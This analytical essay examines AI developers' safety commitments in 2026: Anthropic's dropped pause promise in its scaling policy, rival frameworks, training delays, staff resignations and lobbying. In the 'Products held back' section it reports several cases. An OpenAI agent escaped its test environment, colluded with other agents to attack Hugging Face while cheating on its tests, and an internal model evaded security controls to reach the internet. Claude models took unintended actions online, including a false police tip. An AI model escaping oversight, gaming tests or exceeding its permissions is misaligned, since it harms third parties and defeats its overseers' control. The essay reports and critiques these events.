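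This promise was better than the one DuPont made about CFCs in 1975, because Anthropic described in advance what would require it to stop. It was also influential. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI.

But the promise always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the footnotes. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it widened the exception to cover cases where any developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many readers still thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

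On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are late | Pause training and release | No promise to pause |
| Next threshold for AI that does AI research | A model could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic | A model could fit two years of past AI progress into one |
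| On passing that threshold | Show how the company has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Pursue the company's own safety goals; a strong argument for safety is only a recommendation to the industry |
| Protecting models from theft by hostile states | Required at a future level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Public reporting | Mainly about each new model | Also an overall risk report every three to six months |

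On 10 February, two weeks before the change in the second row, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the old research threshold. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. So Anthropic's models were approaching the old threshold when the company replaced it with a higher one. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although under its own ruling it did not have to make the full safety case.

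Anthropic now publishes its safety goals in a roadmap and grades its own progress on them. It must explain in its risk reports why the benefits of going ahead justify the risks, and the reports cover some models that it uses only internally. If the company justifies going ahead largely by pointing to risks other developers already pose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

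Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse. Neither applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is when people would most want a company to hold back and when it would lose the most by doing so.

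Later versions have changed little on this point. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, and then let the trust request outside reviews of the risk reports. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and keeps the appendix on competitors. It was still the current version when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

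### Would a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic says it made the change because a careful developer that paused alone would leave "the developers with the weakest protections" to set the pace, and would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. An oil company faces the same difficulty when it leaves oil in the ground and its competitors pump more.

The comparison holds only if the other developers would go just as fast without Anthropic, and Amodei doubts they would. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that leading the field lets Anthropic pull other companies towards safer practices but "also accelerates the field."

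In a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley illustrated the dilemma with rough numbers. In this example, AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60% if somebody else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of finishing first, taking part raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to 70%. But if its presence makes everyone hurry, and this lowers both figures by more than ten percentage points, the world would be safer without it. Anthropic's case for taking part depends on the size of this effect, which nobody has measured.

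The timing also weakens the company's case. Anthropic conceded in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the promise before keeping it had required any sacrifice.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later changed their minds. They think the collective problem is real, and they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break or use a footnote to avoid. They also accept that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards.

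They still list real losses. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, whereas a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then defends going ahead will attract much less attention. A pause would also have been a convincing sign that the company took the danger seriously. Other developers may now weaken their own promises without adding the new reports. Anthropic could also have bound itself in less burdensome ways, for instance by promising a minimum number of safety staff.

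In November, Amodei offered a replacement of sorts, writing that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is vaguer than the 2023 policy because it doesn't specify what would change the company's mind. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

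### What other developers say about careless rivals

Anthropic's competitors have also allowed themselves to change their safety requirements in response to one another. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

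Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of the same year is less specific. The company presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says its own adoption of them may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones.

Meta's 2025 framework has the same effect through a definition. Meta promised to stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and the company could not reduce the risk. Once a competitor has released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta's model no longer "uniquely" enables the catastrophe, so the competitor's carelessness can lift Meta's obligation without any announcement from Meta. xAI's framework of August 2025 relies more on test scores than on comparisons with other companies. One of its less demanding limits is that a model should be dishonest less than half the time on a particular test.

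OpenAI's clause is the best of these because outsiders would at least learn that the company had used it. All such clauses are flawed because each company judges for itself whether a rival is careless, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic has added an opposite clause, in which it promises a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

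### Products held back

The earliest well-known case is GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce spam and fake news, so it released only a small version at first. It released the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The delay appears to have been sincere, but OpenAI had no products to sell at the time, so it gave up little by waiting.

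Anthropic had much more to lose in April 2026, when it kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because the model was so good at finding security flaws. It gave access to selected technology companies and other organizations that maintain important software, so they could fix the flaws before attackers had a similar tool. No regulator ordered it to do this. This is limitation, the same kind of restraint Monsanto showed when it stopped selling PCBs for paint.

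Limiting a model's release does not prevent harm it causes while only the company is using it. In July 2026 the public learned that an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) had escaped from its test environment without the company's knowledge. It had worked with other agents to attack the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on its tests. The company also had preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

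OpenAI responded by pausing part of Astra's training for two weeks and putting later training plans on hold (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives both the attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons. Two weeks later, the company confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the critical level and would need stronger safeguards. It delayed training again in September, after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

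OpenAI had warned in advance that such a model would call for extra precautions, and it made a sacrifice by pausing when the warning came true. Its pauses are therefore good evidence that a safety framework can affect a firm's conduct. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese business report, notes that OpenAI said the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had stopped before its agents attacked another company. The pauses were also short, and OpenAI went on to release Astra.

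In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations, even though models are harder to test realistically without it. *Fortune* described one case in which a Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police said it was unacceptable that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident.

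### Six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January, the most expensive delay the company has disclosed. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

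Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Yicai adds that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company's lead is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. The delay looks smaller when compared with how fast AI is improving. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in November that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, so six weeks is a little over a third of one doubling.

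Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic is giving up by pausing. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining a set of models and would spend the six weeks training them further, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that a staff member would probably expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's, could settle such questions. Anthropic has begun to work with some.

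In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the announcement but thinks it falls far short of what the danger requires. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, longer than America's lead over China allows. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

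Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced the six-week delay, a gain of roughly $100 billion at the valuation of its listing less than two weeks earlier. The rise may have had other causes, since rumours had spread over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Even so, it counts against the common excuse that a listed company cannot slow down because its shareholders would revolt. It may also mean that investors expected the delay to cost very little.

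### Faster research

Other evidence from the same month points the other way. After examining Anthropic's internal data, METR reported on 5 November that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). Most of the extra speed probably came from AI helping with the research. Many researchers worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors, and this is an early form of it.

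METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. This is a serious criticism because the risk reports were the main thing Anthropic offered the public in place of its promise to pause. Anthropic removed from METR's published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but a company that wanted to hide how fast it was moving could give the same reason.

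Five days later Anthropic declared that it had passed the research threshold it had raised in February. It based the declaration on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had passed the threshold by itself, though it called this uncertain. An earlier draft of the same filing had warned that Anthropic might soon pass the threshold, so METR's findings may not have caused the declaration.

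Under the policy, passing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything, but the company chose to delay its next model that month.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic listed its shares, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited its dropped promise to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagreed about what Anthropic should do instead.

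### Staff who objected

Staff at AI companies have been much readier to speak publicly than DuPont's were. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He later spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day the company listed its shares. According to Digital Market Reports, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

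On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it.

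Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, since a company may have good reason to protect secrets even from people with good motives. But the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, outside evaluators will learn less, because they depend on staff being willing to tell them where to look.

The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio had urged safety-minded staff the day before to leave the leading developers. Amodei thinks they do more good by choosing where to work. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This "race to the top" could plausibly spread practices that are easy to copy, but it is less likely to persuade a competitor to stop training a model.

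### Lobbying for and against rules

A company that fears a race has good reason to want rules that bind its competitors too. AI developers' lobbying has been only partly consistent with this. In June 2023, weeks after Altman signed the extinction statement, *TIME* revealed that OpenAI had privately asked European officials in 2022 to soften their planned AI law. OpenAI had argued that general-purpose models such as its own should not automatically count as high-risk.

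The next test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Musk supported it. Anthropic first asked legislators to narrow the state's power to act before any harm occurred, and after they amended the bill it judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The governor vetoed it. Anthropic's request is hard to reconcile with its warnings, since penalties after the fact deter least when a disaster would be too large for any company to pay for. Anthropic endorsed California's milder SB 53 the following year.

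Money from the AI industry has gone to both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding, some of it from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, the same month it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI regulation.

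By September 2026 OpenAI's tone had changed so much that Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) titled a report *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Altman said that a shift towards safety would have downsides but be worth it (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, on the same day that Anthropic announced its delay. Developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in AI's intelligence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

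Amodei's proposals are more detailed. He wants laws that require risk assessments, independent testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and a slower pace at the frontier. He also wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. These rules would apply before anyone was hurt, so Anthropic has moved a long way from its position on SB 1047.

DuPont supported limits on CFCs once it had substitutes to sell, and the AI companies may also expect to gain from the rules they propose. A limit on the speed of AI development would protect whichever company was ahead when it took effect. But it would also bind the companies that asked for it, whatever their motives, so legislators do not have to trust them before passing it.

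### Did speaking openly change anything?

Exxon's and DuPont's internal records took decades to come out, but AI companies have warned the public of the danger in advance, which has given governments a chance to act. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House was planning to vet the most powerful models before release, and that other AI leaders had endorsed a proposal by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, for an industry body to test them. Oil companies' forecasts had no comparable effect in the 1980s.

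AI companies have been less open about details that would show how fast they are moving than about the risk of extinction. Unlike a statement about extinction, an account of a recent incident or of a company's research speed could give competitors useful information or customers something to complain about.

The warnings did not restrain the companies quickly either. More than three years passed between the extinction statement and OpenAI's first announced pause in training over such dangers, and the developers built far more powerful models in the meantime. The danger became concrete in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company and AI began to speed up AI research. Governments were also threatening to act. Amodei wrote in September that he was calling for a slower pace partly because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer.

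Anthropic has said that it will extend its pause if it is not satisfied with its safeguards by January, and it plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If the safeguards are late and OpenAI is already training its next model, Anthropic will face a harder decision about whether to keep waiting while a competitor moves ahead. It refused in February to make that decision in advance.
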